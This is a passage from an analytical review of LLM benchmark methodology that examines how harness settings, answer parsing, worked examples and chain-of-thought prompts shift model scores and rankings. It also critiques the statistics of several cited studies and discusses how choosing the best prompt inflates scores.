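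Chance probably contributes to the low correlation. The judge's scores ranged only from 87.2% to 94.8%, and with 406 questions each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points. The correlation doesn't differ significantly from zero (*p* = 0.39), so it isn't good evidence that the two rankings run in opposite directions. But DeepSeek's change is far too large to be due to chance. The models also had different reply length limits, from 200 tokens to 2,048 or no explicit limit, which may have made some replies harder to match than others.

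### The opposing case

Parupudi's *There Is No Neutral Harness* (August 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about leaderboards. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 harness configurations. The items came from ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of a short scene. In 24 of the configurations, the model wrote a reply; these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options. The other two configurations compared likelihoods. All the prompts were zero-shot, so this study doesn't compare prompting strategies either.

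Gemma-4-31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the configuration. Relative to the reference leaderboard, the average configuration reversed the order of about 29% of all pairs of models. Four different models came first under at least one configuration:

| Format | Configurations | First place | Winning score (%) | Lead (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "A." | 6 | Gemma-4-31B | 87–89 | 158–206 |
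| Options labelled "(A)" | 6 | Gemma-4-31B | 81–82 | 187–240 |
| Options labelled "A)", with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma-4-31B (4), Qwen3-14B (2) | 74–75 | 7–27 |
| Options labelled "1." | 6 | Qwen3-14B | 60–63 | 91–292 |
| Likelihoods | 2 | Llama-3.3-70B (1), Mixtral-8x7B (1) | 61 | 1–3 |

The two likelihood configurations produce much of the headline results. Without them, only two models ever come first. Llama-3.3-70B leads one likelihood configuration by one item and Mixtral-8x7B leads the other by three, and Parupudi describes the order of those two as a coin flip. Mixtral-8x7B still comes notably close to the top under likelihood scoring for a model that ranks eleventh on the reference leaderboard.

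The 31% score almost certainly comes from a likelihood configuration too. With the options in their original order, Gemma-4-31B answered the same 41% of items correctly in all four written formats, so each format scored at least 41%. Reordering the options changed its score by only about a point in the "A." and "(A)" formats.

These configurations also differ from the others in their prompts, which contain the question but not the list of options, so the model never sees the four choices together. Many exam questions start with "Which of the following" and make little sense without the list. Parupudi finds that the choice between written replies and likelihoods affects more answers than the prompt format or the order of the options does, but part of this effect may come from leaving the list out of the prompt.

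The change of winner between letters and digits doesn't depend on likelihoods. Gemma-4-31B won all six configurations with options labelled "A.", and Qwen3-14B won all six with digits, both by large margins. Parupudi treats the two formats as a matched pair that differ in their labels, but their closing instructions also differ. One is "Answer with the letter only:" and the other is "Answer (1-4):". The harness cut off every reply after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it contained no letter or digit of the expected kind. A model that starts with a few words of explanation could therefore lose the mark before it reaches its answer.

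The questions are the same, so this may be why the winning score falls from about 88% to about 62% when the labels change. Parupudi recorded how often the code found no answer, but left separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. The result would support Hua and colleagues' argument that the marking is at fault if most of the lost marks came from unreadable replies, and would count against it if the models chose different options.

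#### Which items separate neighbouring models?

Parupudi also looked for the items that produce the gaps between neighbouring models on the reference leaderboard. An item is stable for a model if its mark is the same under all 26 configurations, and unstable otherwise. For the average model, 85% of the items are unstable.

For each pair of neighbouring models, between 72 and 336 items are stable for both. On those items, the two models have identical marks in five of the eleven pairs, differ on a single item in four, and have differences that cancel out in the other two. One pair is tied on the whole benchmark. For the other ten, unstable items account for an average of 95.7% of the gap. Parupudi concludes that the stable items don't support the leaderboard's order for neighbouring models.

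The 95.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In those ten pairs, an average of 154 items, or 4.2% of the benchmark, are stable for both models. The other 95.8% are unstable for at least one model, so a gap spread evenly over the whole benchmark would produce almost the same figure.

Pooling the ten pairs raises the share to 99.7%, more than an even spread would give. But a stable item can separate two models only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times, which is rare for models of similar ability. The near-ties on stable items are therefore partly a result of how stable items are defined. The results do show that few individual answers stay the same under every change of harness, although including the two likelihood configurations makes this much less likely.

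The items that best distinguish strong models from weak ones are somewhat less stable than the rest. Among the 100 most discriminating items, the average item is unstable for 96% of the models. This matters for evaluators who shorten a benchmark to its most informative items. On the full benchmark, four models could come first under some configuration. On average, 5.1 models could do so with 100 random items, and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items.

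### When a new strategy makes answers harder to read

GraphInstruct provides more direct evidence about strategies, because Wei and colleagues counted the outputs that their code couldn't read. At level L2, where a graph has to meet at least four constraints at once, the parse failures of the two weaker GPT models varied widely with the strategy:

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini: parse failures (%) | GPT-4o-mini: score | GPT-3.5: parse failures (%) | GPT-3.5: score |
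|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 34.3 | 0.726 | 36.9 | 0.706 |
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 0.585 | 44.2 | 0.608 |
| Few-shot | 56.4 | 0.427 | 59.0 | 0.423 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 61.7 | 0.451 | 59.8 | 0.512 |

For both models, scores fall as parse failures rise, except that few-shot chain-of-thought scores higher than few-shot despite slightly more failures. Worked examples made parse failures more common here, even though they might be expected to teach a model the required format.

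Parse failures can't explain the whole effect of prompting strategy. Moving from zero-shot to few-shot raised GPT-4o-mini's parse failure rate by 11.8 percentage points. Even if every additional output that failed to parse would otherwise have earned full marks, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.118. It fell by 0.158, so at least a quarter of the drop has another cause, such as worse graphs among the outputs that did parse. By the same calculation, fewer parse failures can account for at most 0.103 of the 0.141 gain from zero-shot chain-of-thought.

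Over the whole study, 7.1% of outputs could not be parsed, and these failures were concentrated in the weakest models. The twelve combinations of model, strategy and level with the highest failure rates all involve GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B. Parse failures are therefore less likely to explain rank changes higher up the leaderboard, such as GPT-4.1's move from seventh place under zero-shot prompting to third under few-shot.

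Code can also misread an answer without reporting a failure. On ARC-Challenge, Manik and Wang compared answer-only prompts with prompts that allowed a short rationale, and also ran an alternative parser on the same replies. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models on 500 questions.

| Strategy | Answer format | Usual marking (%) | Alternative parser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Answer only | 57.9 | 72.9 |
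| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Answer only | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Short reasoning, marked answer | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Short reasoning, marked answer | 82.3 | 85.8 |

Changing the answer format raised the accuracy of few-shot chain-of-thought from 63.8% to 82.3%, but some of that gain may come from the added reasoning. Comparing the two parsers better isolates the effect of scoring, because both were applied to identical replies. With the answer-only format, the alternative parser added 5.8 points to few-shot chain-of-thought and 15.0 points to chain-of-thought without examples.

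In the answer-only format, the choice of parser changed which strategy scored higher. With the usual parser, examples appeared to help by 5.9 points. With the alternative parser, the prompt without examples scored 3.3 points higher. That prompt also scored higher with both parsers in the new format, so an evaluator who used only the original prompts and parser would have recommended the wrong strategy for these models.

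Missing answers explain little of this, because the usual code found an answer in about 97% or more of the answer-only replies. In many cases, though, it apparently picked out the wrong letter. The clearest example is Phi-4-Reasoning, which was tested on a separate set of 238 ARC-Challenge questions. The code found an answer in every zero-shot reply, so a count of parse failures would have shown no problem. It marked 30.3% of the replies correct, while a more lenient search of the full replies marked 84.9% correct. The model's true accuracy could be lower than 84.9%, because the lenient search may give credit for letters the model mentioned only in passing.

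### Is a formatting failure a lack of ability?

Manik and Wang regard these failures as a real weakness in a model meant for practical use, because correct reasoning is of little use if the answer doesn't appear where the software can extract it. Pall considers strict marking the right measure of how a model will perform in a system that depends on exact formatting, but a poor measure of whether the model reasoned correctly. A reader can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a low-scoring model is bad at reasoning or at formatting its answers.

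Whether the failure should count against a model depends on the prompt's instructions and whether the model had a fair chance to follow them. GraphInstruct requires graphs in a particular code-like format, and level L0 tests little beyond the ability to produce it, so an unreadable graph is a failure at that task. Leaving "Rs." off a sum of money is unimportant unless the prompt called for the currency.

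Phi-4-Reasoning's answers on GSM8K were probably missing because the model was still reasoning when it reached the token limit. The harness stopped each reply at 512 tokens, and the replies averaged about 2,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 512 tokens of English. The missing answers matter to someone who needs short answers, but they are little evidence about the model's arithmetic or its ability to follow a format when it has enough space.

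When unreadable replies earn nothing, a score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of replies that are readable × accuracy among the readable replies

Suppose a new strategy raises the share of replies the parser can read from 60% to 90%, while accuracy among those replies stays at 70%. The strategy raises the score by 21 points, from 42% to 63%, even though the readable replies are no more accurate. A better parser might have produced the same gain without a new prompt.

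Accuracy among readable replies isn't a pure measure of ability either, because those replies may not represent the whole benchmark. If a model reaches its length limit on long problems, most of its readable replies will be to short ones. A new strategy that helps it finish some of the long problems could lower its accuracy among readable replies even though it solves more of the benchmark.

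## Why does the same strategy help one model and hurt another?

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B both scored 0.807 zero-shot on GraphInstruct's numerical tasks (level L3). When Wei and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4.1's score fell to 0.714 and Qwen3.5-35B's rose to 0.860. Researchers have offered three main explanations for differences like this. Some models copy worked examples instead of adapting them to the task. Written reasoning can introduce errors into a task that a model could do directly. Training may already make a model reason unprompted, so asking it to reason adds little. The evidence for copying and for training is fairly good, but much of the evidence that reasoning adds errors can be explained in other ways.

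### Copying from worked examples

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Harm to Help* that all five reasoning models they tested did worse with examples in the prompt than without, even though the examples should have been close to ideal. For each question, their code searched about 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and added them to the prompt with full solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Adding more examples made the loss larger. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4–8%.

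In one of their cases, the target problem had a row of 16 chairs in which no three adjacent chairs could all be occupied. The example in the prompt had a stricter rule, that no two adjacent chairs could both be occupied. The model applied the stricter rule to the target and so solved a different problem.

Another of their cases is less convincing. The example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model's solution then assumed that the odd-position and even-position digits of a number divisible by 22 both add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as a copying error. But the step is correct if the number uses each digit once, because the digits then total 36 and the number can be divisible by 11 only if both sums are 18. The last digit must also be even, so the mistake may be that the solution left out this condition.

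Another experiment supports the copying explanation more directly. Wang and colleagues had two of the models write their reasoning with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the models answered. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt, but lower than with no example. The example therefore seems to reduce accuracy both while the model reasons and when it answers.

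Models can copy the style of an example as well as its content. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), Mathstral, a specialised mathematics model, solved 83.8% of GSM8K zero-shot but at most 74.1% with human-written solutions as examples. A Qwen model's score fell from 88.6% to 83.4%. A likely reason is that these models imitate the human solutions instead of reasoning in their own way, which works better for them.

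Worked examples make little difference to some other models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and several other model families on GSM8K and MATH. It compared zero-shot with few-shot chain-of-thought, so every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Examples raised GSM8K scores at first, mainly because they led models to write answers in a form the scoring code could read. After the researchers corrected the code, examples no longer improved the stronger models' scores. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" also made little difference in most settings, which suggests that these models weren't relying on the content.

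Small or old models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B still gained from examples after the correction, probably because the examples supplied steps that these models couldn't generate alone. Qwen2.5 generally did better with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as examples than with ordinary examples, although examples of this kind lowered scores in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two experiments used different benchmarks, but together they suggest that training a model to reason makes examples more likely to harm it.

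### Does reasoning itself add errors?

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports one of the largest losses from a more elaborate prompt. Jin and Chen showed three models a task description with a correct program and asked whether the program met the description. The table gives the percentage of correct programs each model accepted on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks.

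| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation | Verdict, explanation, fix | Compare behaviour, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o scored 41.4 points lower with the three-part prompt than with the simplest one, while Gemini scored 6.1 points lower. Jin and Chen conclude that asking for explanations and fixes makes models look for faults that aren't there.

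This is weak evidence that reasoning causes the errors, because the three-part prompt asked for the verdict first. If the models answered in that order, the explanation came too late to influence the verdict. The instruction to explain and repair a fault may instead have suggested that there was one. The results in the last column fit this reading. The prompt there had the model describe what the program should do and what it does before reaching a verdict, and GPT-4o accepted far more programs than it did with no reasoning.

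Every program in the table was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The results show how often each model rejects correct programs, but not how well it can tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

GPT-4.1's drop on GraphInstruct's numerical tasks is a better candidate, because there the reasoning comes before the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning let numerical errors build up. The same prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on graph editing from 0.779 to 0.853, so reasoning doesn't harm the model in general. But the numerical scores alone can't confirm the explanation, because an increase in unreadable outputs could also have caused the 0.093 drop.

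Elsewhere, some losses from reasoning prompts come from unreadable outputs. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning in several languages, and one level requires answers in JSON, a structured data format. A reasoning prompt lowered the share of valid JSON answers for 11 of 13 models, including a fall from 70.4% to 7.3% for Mistral-7B. The reasoning probably used up space the models needed for the answer.

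### Models that already reason

How much a prompting strategy changes a model's score depends partly on what the model does with the question alone. If it already works through the problem, asking it to do so should change little, as with o3 Mini. Examples could even lower its score by replacing its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

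Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven small reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), on six sets of mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompts gave higher accuracy than the bare question in 61 of 84 comparisons. Results for three of the distilled models on AIME 2024, which also has 30 problems, help explain the disagreement.

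| Model | Bare question (%) | Zero-shot chain-of-thought (%) | Few-shot chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| R1-14B | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33.0 |
| R1-32B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

Something probably went wrong when the larger models received the bare question, since the 32-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be so much worse at mathematics than the 8-billion one. Ge and colleagues found that many replies to bare questions contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while others contained long runs of self-correction. R1-32B averaged 414 self-corrections per AIME problem with the bare question and fewer than three with examples. When the prompt contained examples, correct replies on MATH often had only about 100 tokens of reasoning, probably because the models copied the examples' length.

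In these tests, copying helped models whose own reasoning had failed to start or to stop. R1-8B had the highest score on the bare AIME questions. Both chain-of-thought prompts lowered its score there and on AMC 2023, another competition set, where it fell from 62.5% to 50.0% and 52.5%. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 11 correct answers to one is hard to attribute to chance. The results are compatible with DeepSeek's advice if prompts mainly help reasoning models that are malfunctioning.

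Under this explanation, the wording of the zero-shot prompt also matters. A model can reason unprompted if the prompt leaves the form of the reply open, but not if the prompt allows only an answer and the model has no separate space for reasoning, so the gain from chain-of-thought will look larger in the second case. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists earlier studies with both kinds of baseline. Some of the listed results are also consistent with prompting becoming less useful as models improve. Khan found in 2025 that a constrained form of chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5, and a 2026 study of Python coding found that newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts or lost accuracy.

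Some prompt effects fit none of the three explanations. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, although the changes balanced out over the whole set. Neither prompt contained examples or asked for reasoning.

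### The two-by-two design for GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5's total scores on GraphInstruct show how the effects of examples and reasoning combine:

| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | 0.754 | 0.786 | +0.032 |
| **Solved examples** | 0.738 | 0.713 | −0.025 |
| **Effect of examples** | −0.016 | −0.073 | |

Reasoning helps GPT-3.5 when the prompt has no examples and hurts it when the prompt has them. If the separate effects of examples and reasoning added up, few-shot chain-of-thought would score 0.754 − 0.016 + 0.032 = 0.770. The actual score is 0.057 lower, so combining them does harm that neither does alone. An evaluator who tested reasoning only with examples, or only without them, would be wrong about whether it helps in the other case.

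The numerical tasks in L3 account for most of this. Reasoning raised GPT-3.5's L3 score from 0.784 to 0.808 without examples, but lowered it from 0.802 to 0.609 with them. L3 makes up 20% of the total, so that 0.193 drop takes about 0.039 off the total score, more than the net loss of 0.025. On the other five levels combined, reasoning helped GPT-3.5 even with examples in the prompt. The code couldn't parse 45% of the model's L3 outputs under few-shot chain-of-thought, so part of the loss probably comes from broken formatting rather than worse reasoning about graphs.

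### Does the effect belong to the model family?

Wei and colleagues claim that whether chain-of-thought helps or hurts a model depends on the model's family, not its capability. Their main evidence compares zero-shot prompting with few-shot chain-of-thought, which adds both examples and reasoning steps. The table uses the published total scores to separate the effects of these two changes.

| Model | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, with examples | Few-shot chain-of-thought minus zero-shot |
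|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.037 | +0.030 | +0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.030 | +0.018 | +0.040 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.033 | +0.031 | +0.050 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.032 | −0.025 | −0.041 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.032 | −0.027 | −0.037 |
| GPT-4o | −0.019 | −0.021 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.011 | −0.039 | −0.002 |

The claim is wrong as a general statement about chain-of-thought. When the prompt has no examples, reasoning helps the two weaker GPT models about as much as it helps Qwen3.5, and it hurts the two stronger GPT models. The last column is also weak evidence for a shared GPT effect, since the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are within the 0.005 that Wei and colleagues treat as noise.

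A narrower version of the claim fits the data better than the paper's own comparison. When the prompt already contains examples, adding reasoning lowers the scores of all four GPT models and raises the scores of all three Qwen3.5 models. Capability can't easily explain this difference, because GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B have almost the same zero-shot total (0.813 and 0.809). But models in one family share much of their training, so the seven results are closer to two independent observations than to seven.

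Wei and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen3.5's pretraining data contained more code, mathematics and worked reasoning. Their results point to another possibility, that Qwen3.5 has a built-in thinking mode that the prompt partly replaces or triggers. Adding "Let's think step by step" produced much more reasoning from Qwen3.5 than from other models. It increased the tokens used per valid graph by between about 1,070 and 2,020 for the three Qwen3.5 models, and by between 155 and 590 for the five other models with published figures.

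A control experiment on Qwen3.5-35B fits this explanation. The model generated new answers without any feedback and scored 0.800 with thinking off and 0.874 with thinking on. Its zero-shot score of 0.809 is close to the thinking-off score, so it probably did little thinking in the zero-shot run. If so, the "family" effect may really come from reasoning training, which a chain-of-thought prompt brings out when the harness leaves thinking off.

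Results on other tasks also suggest that a model's family does not determine whether reasoning prompts help or hurt it. In the spatial reasoning tests of *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, a reasoning prompt lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier Qwen model, by 15.6 points on one level. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 to 18 points on four levels of the same benchmark, but on GraphInstruct it gained only 0.010 from a reasoning prompt without examples and nothing from one with examples.

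### Are weaker models more sensitive?

Wei and colleagues also claim that prompt sensitivity tends to fall as capability rises. They fitted a straight line across the 11 models to predict the standard deviation of each model's four scores from its average score. The slope is −0.073, so a model with an average score 0.1 lower has a standard deviation about 0.007 higher. Average score accounts for 40% of the variation in sensitivity (*R*² = 0.40).

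The statistical support is weaker than the paper's *p*-value of 0.015 implies. That value matches a normal approximation, which is too generous for 11 models. The usual test for a slope uses a *t* distribution with *n* − 2 = 9 degrees of freedom:

*t* = −√[0.398 × 9 / (1 − 0.398)] = −2.44, which gives *p* ≈ 0.037.

Wei and colleagues also resampled the models 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval for the slope of −0.135 to +0.002, just including zero. The slope stayed negative whenever they left out a single model. But leaving out one model at a time can't reveal whether a trend depends on several similar models, and this one depends on three. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B have standard deviations of 0.022 to 0.027, while the other eight models range from 0.007 to 0.019. A line fitted to those eight alone has a slope of about +0.06 and an *R*² of only 0.07. GraphInstruct therefore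 shows that its three weakest models are unusually sensitive, but not that sensitivity falls steadily as models improve. Those three also produce most of the unreadable outputs, which may partly explain their sensitivity.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, provide broader support for a link between model size and prompt sensitivity. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions with small changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive than those that were not. Few-shot examples also reduced sensitivity.

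Unlike the measure in GraphInstruct, Qin and colleagues' measure tracks how much the influence of particular words and word combinations on the model's output changes between templates. Most of the important influences changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, so a model can be sensitive by this measure without any change in its score. Qin and colleagues also varied only the template within a strategy, and a model that is stable under such changes could still respond strongly to a new strategy. A high rank doesn't guarantee stability when the harness changes either, as Gemma-4-31B's scores varied widely in Parupudi's tests.

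## Does testing with one strategy put prompt-sensitive models at a disadvantage?

Wei and colleagues conclude from GraphInstruct that single-strategy evaluations "systematically disadvantage prompt-sensitive models". They present this as following from their finding that weaker models' scores vary more across strategies, but they never show that it does. Variation alone doesn't imply a disadvantage, because a single strategy can raise a model's score above its usual level as well as lower it.

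Whether a prompt-sensitive model is at a disadvantage depends on what the score is meant to estimate. It could be the model's performance under the tested prompt, its average over a range of reasonable prompts, or its best performance on any of them. If the evaluator picks the strategy at random, a sensitive model is at a disadvantage only when the score is meant to estimate its best performance. If every model gets the same fixed strategy, as on most leaderboards, a sensitive model can gain or lose.

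### Three possible targets

A company that has already settled on a prompt needs only the scores under that prompt to choose the best model for it. If a prompt-sensitive model scores low, that is the right score for the company to use, even if the model would have done better with another prompt.

Most people who read a leaderboard will write prompts of their own, so they may care more about a model's average. If there are *K* reasonable strategies, the average for model *m* is:

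*A*(*m*) = [*S*(*m*, *s*₁) + *S*(*m*, *s*₂) + … + *S*(*m*, *s*_K)] / *K*

If an evaluator picks one of the *K* strategies uniformly at random, the expected score is exactly *A*(*m*), however sensitive the model is. Sensitivity doesn't lower the expected score, but it makes a single score less reliable, because that score typically differs from the average by about one standard deviation.

Testing with one strategy can even help prompt-sensitive models reach the top of a leaderboard. Suppose one model scores 80 under every strategy, while five others each have an even chance of scoring 86 or 74 under any given strategy, independently of one another. All six models average 80, but the steady one ranks first only if the other five all score 74. The probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

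Someone who is willing to try several prompts and keep the most successful one cares about the best score. A randomly chosen strategy falls short of it by an expected amount of:

shortfall(*m*) = max *S*(*m*, *s*) − *A*(*m*)

The shortfall is zero for a model that scores the same under every strategy and positive for any other model. If two models' scores follow the same pattern but one model's scores are spread twice as widely, that model's shortfall is twice as large. The shortfall also depends on the pattern of the scores, even when the standard deviation is the same. With four strategies and a standard deviation of σ, it ranges from 0.58σ, when three strategies work equally well and one works badly, to 1.73σ, when one works well and the other three work equally badly.

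### A fixed strategy can flatter a sensitive model

The same calculation on GraphInstruct's published totals shows how much the choice of strategy matters. The table lists the 11 models from most to least sensitive and shows how far each model's average, zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought scores fall below its best score.

| Model | Standard deviation | Best minus average | Best minus zero-shot | Best minus few-shot chain-of-thought |
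|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.052 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
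| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0 |

The expected shortfall from a random strategy rises closely with sensitivity, as the derivation predicts, but the zero-shot shortfall does not. Llama-3.1-8B, the third most sensitive model, loses the least from zero-shot testing, while Qwen3.5-35B loses the most. Under few-shot chain-of-thought, the three most sensitive models lose the most, and six of the others lose nothing. An evaluator could therefore use the same benchmark to support or undermine the claim that testing with one strategy puts prompt-sensitive models at a disadvantage, depending on the strategy they chose.

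Zero-shot testing also overstates the average scores of the three most sensitive models. Their zero-shot scores are 0.004 to 0.017 above their averages across prompting strategies, while seven of the other eight models score below their own averages. With few-shot chain-of-thought, the same three models score 0.022 to 0.035 below their averages.

The results from Aali and colleagues fit the claim better. Qwen3 4B was the most sensitive of their six models, and its score under HELM's standard prompt was 7.6 points below its average over the five prompting methods. For o3 Mini, the least sensitive, the difference was 1.7 points. HELM's prompt put the more sensitive model at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on which prompts go into the average. Three of the five methods asked for step-by-step reasoning, which helped Qwen3 4B far more than o3 Mini, so an average with fewer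 reasoning prompts would have shown a smaller gap.

### When the average and the best disagree

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have nearly equal zero-shot scores on GraphInstruct, but GPT-4.1 is much more sensitive.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.850 |
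| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.816 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.834 |

Llama has the higher average and scores higher under three of the four strategies, although its zero-shot lead of 0.003 is too small to mean much. GPT-4.1's best score is 0.016 higher than Llama's. An evaluator who picked one strategy at random would have a three in four chance of ranking Llama first. That ranking is right for someone who can't control how people will prompt the model, but someone who can put worked examples in every prompt would do better with GPT-4.1.

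The second person would still choose GPT-4.1 after considering token use. At its best, it used about 2,300 tokens for each valid graph, compared with about 3,400 for Llama at its best. But GPT-4.1's lead in score depends on using one strategy for the whole benchmark. If the strategy can differ between GraphInstruct's six levels, Llama's best total is 0.864 and GPT-4.1's is 0.860, which is effectively a tie. An evaluator who compares best attainable scores therefore needs to specify what may vary.

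Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that anyone choosing a model for an application should compare models' best scores, because companies routinely tune the prompt to the model before deploying it. They tested five anonymised models on three public benchmarks and five sets of business tasks from the software company SAP. For each model and task, an automatic optimiser rewrote the instruction using training and validation questions, and the researchers then scored the model with the new instruction on separate test questions.

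On GSM8K, the top model changed from a closed commercial one to an open model with only 8 billion parameters. Sadjoli and colleagues measured how much the rankings changed overall with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, so about six of the ten pairs kept their order. It ranged from 0.95 for sorting users' requests into three categories to −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant.

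These figures probably overstate how much tuning itself changes a ranking. With five models, swapping two adjacent models lowers tau by 0.2, even if their scores were almost equal. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Tuning also lowered some models' scores, so an optimised prompt isn't necessarily the best one available.

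### How picking the best prompt inflates a score

Comparing best scores creates a bias in the other direction, because it favours scores that are high by chance. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten prompts, each score on a benchmark the size of GPQA (446 items) has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3.6 points too high on average. With four prompts, the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

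In practice the errors are correlated, because every prompt uses the same items. If the correlation is *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 3.6 points to 2.6. For a model that gives the same answers whatever the prompt, *r* is close to 1 and picking the best score adds almost nothing. Models whose answers keep changing have a lower *r* and gain more, so ranking models by their best observed scores can favour unstable ones. The inflation is smaller when one prompt is much better than the rest, because chance then has less influence on which prompt scores highest.

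The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, says that failing to do this is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final score.

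This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. A quarter of GPQA is about 110 items, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±9 points, compared with nearly ±5 for the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more.

A small tuning set can also lead the evaluator to pick a bad prompt. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt that the optimiser MIPROv2 selected, compared with 64.7% under HELM's standard prompt and 68.5% with plain zero-shot chain-of-thought. A score based on 35 questions has a margin of about ±15 points, so MIPROv2 could easily have selected the wrong prompt.

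Wei and colleagues tried to measure this inflation on GraphInstruct. They chose the best strategy for each level using some of the instruction templates, then scored it on the others. Scores fell by 0.030 to 0.068, which they attribute to losing the advantage of choosing and testing on the same instructions. That explanation doesn't fit their figures. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 0.056, although only one of the 30 strategy choices changed. Each choice affects one level in one fifth of the data, so even a strategy that was 0.1 worse would lower the total by only about 0.005. Most of the drop probably comes from how the test divided and averaged the instructions. When they grouped the templates more finely, scores changed by −0.015 to +0.011. Inflation is likely to be small on this benchmark because each total score is based on about 4,000 outputs.

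### When developers choose their own prompts

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) examined how far prompt choice could change MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models. These models convert a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for or group texts with similar meanings. Many of them accept a short instruction describing the task. MTEB runs each model with a single instruction per task, and developers can replace the default with their own.

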